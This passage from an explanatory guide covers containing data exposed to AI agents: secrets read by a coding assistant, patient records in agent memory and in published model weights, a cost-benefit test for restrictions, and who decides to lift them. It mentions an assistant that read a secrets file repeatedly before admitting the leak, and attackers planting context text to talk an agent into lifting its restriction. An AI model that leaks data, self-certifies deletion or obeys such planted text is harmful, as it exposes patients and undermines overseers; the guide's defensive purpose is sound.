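2. The secrets went into ten context windows and to the outside AI service each time. The company should also check transcripts, memory notes and anything the assistant wrote in those sessions.
3. The company can delete its own copies but can't validate deletion at the AI service.
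4. The AI service received the secrets. Unless the company had approved it as a reader, that was a disclosure.
5. The company can replace each password and token, then confirm that the old ones fail.

The outcome is "neutralised", even though the third step failed. The assistant had rightly advised replacing the credentials. The restriction ends separately for each secret, so the company could lift it for the access token on the first day while an engineer was still working out how to change a production password without stopping the service.

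Replacing a password doesn't undo what someone has already done with it. The first exposure may have been three weeks before anyone noticed, so the company should check how each account was used over that whole period. If an intruder used the token for the human resources system to copy employees' files, those files need their own assessment, which is likely to have a worse outcome.

The company also has to prevent an eleventh read, because if it puts the new passwords in the same file, the next session will probably read them too. TechRadar quotes NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika as saying that agents don't retain rules between sessions, so a warning given in one session won't protect the next. The lasting fix is credential injection, described earlier.

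### A patient record summarised into memory

Suppose the clinic's agent opens a patient record on Monday and saves a note that the patient needs a 90-minute treatment every second week. On Wednesday, another session reads the note and includes it in a summary of the week's bookings. On Friday, B notices that neither the note nor the summary has a label.

The exposure record shows that the agent read the patient record, so staff can go straight to tracing where the data went. The Monday session has ended and its context window is gone. The note and the summary still exist, as do their index entries and any backups made since Monday. The model's host may also keep its own copies for some weeks. The 90-minute bookings are still in the staff schedule, where E can see them.

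The clinic restores the memory store to its state on Sunday night and deletes the later backups. It then searches the restored store for the patient's name and for anything saved after Sunday. Tests by Zhang and colleagues showed that asking the agent what it remembers would be a weak check. The bookings have to stay, so A decides whether their length reveals the treatment and, if it does, changes how the schedule displays them.

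Staff also have to review every write by a session that read the note or the summary. If one of those sessions told E about the treatment, the clinic has to assess the disclosure under the four factors. The patient is named and E, a colleague, has read the message, so the clinic would have to rely mainly on who E is and what it had done to reduce the risk.

The outcome becomes "undone by clean-up" only once the checks are complete. Until then, the software should apply {A, B, C} to any session that reads the note or the summary. If the memory system has merged notes and lost track of their sources, the restriction has to cover every session that uses the memory store. That would be disruptive, so the clinic could give the agent an empty store for ordinary work in the meantime. NIST similarly advises organisations to plan how staff will keep working while a contaminated system is out of use.

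### Patient records in a published model

In the third case, a software supplier trains a scheduling model on logs from the clinic and publishes the weights. Hundreds of people download them before anyone realises that the logs contained patient records.

The model trained on the records, so staff should count them as read, even though the model may have memorised very little. The data may now be in every downloaded copy and every model made from one. The supplier can withdraw the file and retrain its own model from scratch without the logs, but the exposure from the published model is irreversible because the supplier can't delete the copies on other people's computers and the clinic can't change the diagnoses.

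Anyone using that model with a permitted-readers rule should start every session with P = {A, B, C}. For most users this would make the model useless, which is a good reason to stop using it. The clinic can avoid the restriction by switching its agent to a model that was never trained on the records. This ends the exposure of its own agent but does not affect the copies elsewhere.

The published copies also limit what a write restriction can achieve. An outsider can question a downloaded copy directly and train it further to recover more. If the clinic kept using the model, a restriction would still prevent an accidental disclosure to E, who isn't looking for anything, but it would do little to stop a determined attacker.

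The clinic still has to assess the disclosure. The memorisation tests described earlier could support a claim that nobody can extract the records, but they would be weaker evidence for this model than for a hosted one.

### Weighing an uncertain risk

Staff will often be unsure whether a copy remains or whether the agent would ever reveal it. They can then compare the cost of the restriction with the loss it prevents. Write p₀ for the chance of a disclosure in the next year without the restriction, p₁ for the chance with it, L for the cost of a disclosure and c for the yearly cost of the restriction. The restriction is worth keeping if

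(p₀ − p₁) × L > c

Suppose a disclosure would cost the clinic $500,000 and the restriction costs $2,000 a year in staff time (both figures are invented). The restriction breaks even if it reduces the annual chance of disclosure by 0.4 percentage points (2,000 / 500,000), and the clinic should lift it only if the reduction is smaller than that. Reducing the chance from 1% to 0.7% prevents an expected loss of $1,500 a year, which is less than the restriction costs. Reducing it from 1% to 0.1% prevents an expected loss of $4,500 a year, which makes the restriction worth keeping.

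Testing the agent can rarely show that the chance is this low. If an agent sends 50,000 messages a year and each is equally likely to leak, the yearly chance of a leak stays below 0.4% only if fewer than one message in about 12.5 million leaks. To establish that with 95% confidence, the clinic would need about 37 million test messages without a leak. Evidence that the data is gone is much easier to obtain, so the procedure is to check for copies before assessing the agent's behaviour.

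Relying only on the most likely estimate can also lead to the wrong decision. Suppose staff think there is an 80% probability that the restriction prevents a 0.1% chance of disclosure, and a 20% probability that it prevents a 2% chance because of an undiscovered copy. The 0.1% figure is well below the break-even point, but the average, 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%, is above it, so the clinic should keep the restriction.

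Waiting for better information is often worthwhile, because the clinic can lift a restriction later but can't take back a disclosure. If the model's host will delete its copies in 30 days, keeping the restriction until then costs about $164. The clinic could also look for a cheaper restriction. For example, letting the agent send E only standard messages with an appointment time might cost much less and prevent nearly as many leaks.

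L is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. Patients bear much of the harm from a leaked diagnosis, so a clinic that counts only its own fines and legal fees will lift restrictions too early. The calculation can't override a legal duty, such as the duty to treat an unexplained disclosure as a breach.

### Who should decide

In the simplest outcome, the exposure record shows that the data never left the context window, and the agent's software can follow a fixed rule to rewind the session and restore P automatically. The other three outcomes require judgement, so the data's owners should decide, as with declassification, which means A decides for patient records.

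The exposed agent should not decide whether its own exposure is irreversible. It can't inspect the host's logs, the backups or its own weights, so its statement that it no longer has the data is not evidence. An attacker may have planted text in its context window to persuade it to lift the restriction. Its decision could also reveal the secret, if it tended to ask for release after reading some diagnoses and not others. A model with a fresh context window avoids the last two problems if it receives only the exposure record, and it could help staff find copies they have missed. But it still couldn't confirm what is in a host's logs.

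The agent can still report what it knows. The coding assistant's admission that it had leaked secrets helped the engineer, but it came only after the assistant had read the file many times. Staff should treat such a report as a reason to start the procedure, and should not assume that nothing happened if there is no report.

A approves lifting the restriction, but may be biased toward doing so because A wants the agent back at work and bears most of the inconvenience. If an exposure might be irreversible, B or C could check the evidence before A signs, since both are allowed to read the record. A should write down which copies staff found, how they confirmed each deletion and what remains uncertain, so that someone can reopen the decision if another copy turns up. If nobody decides, the restriction should stay in place.
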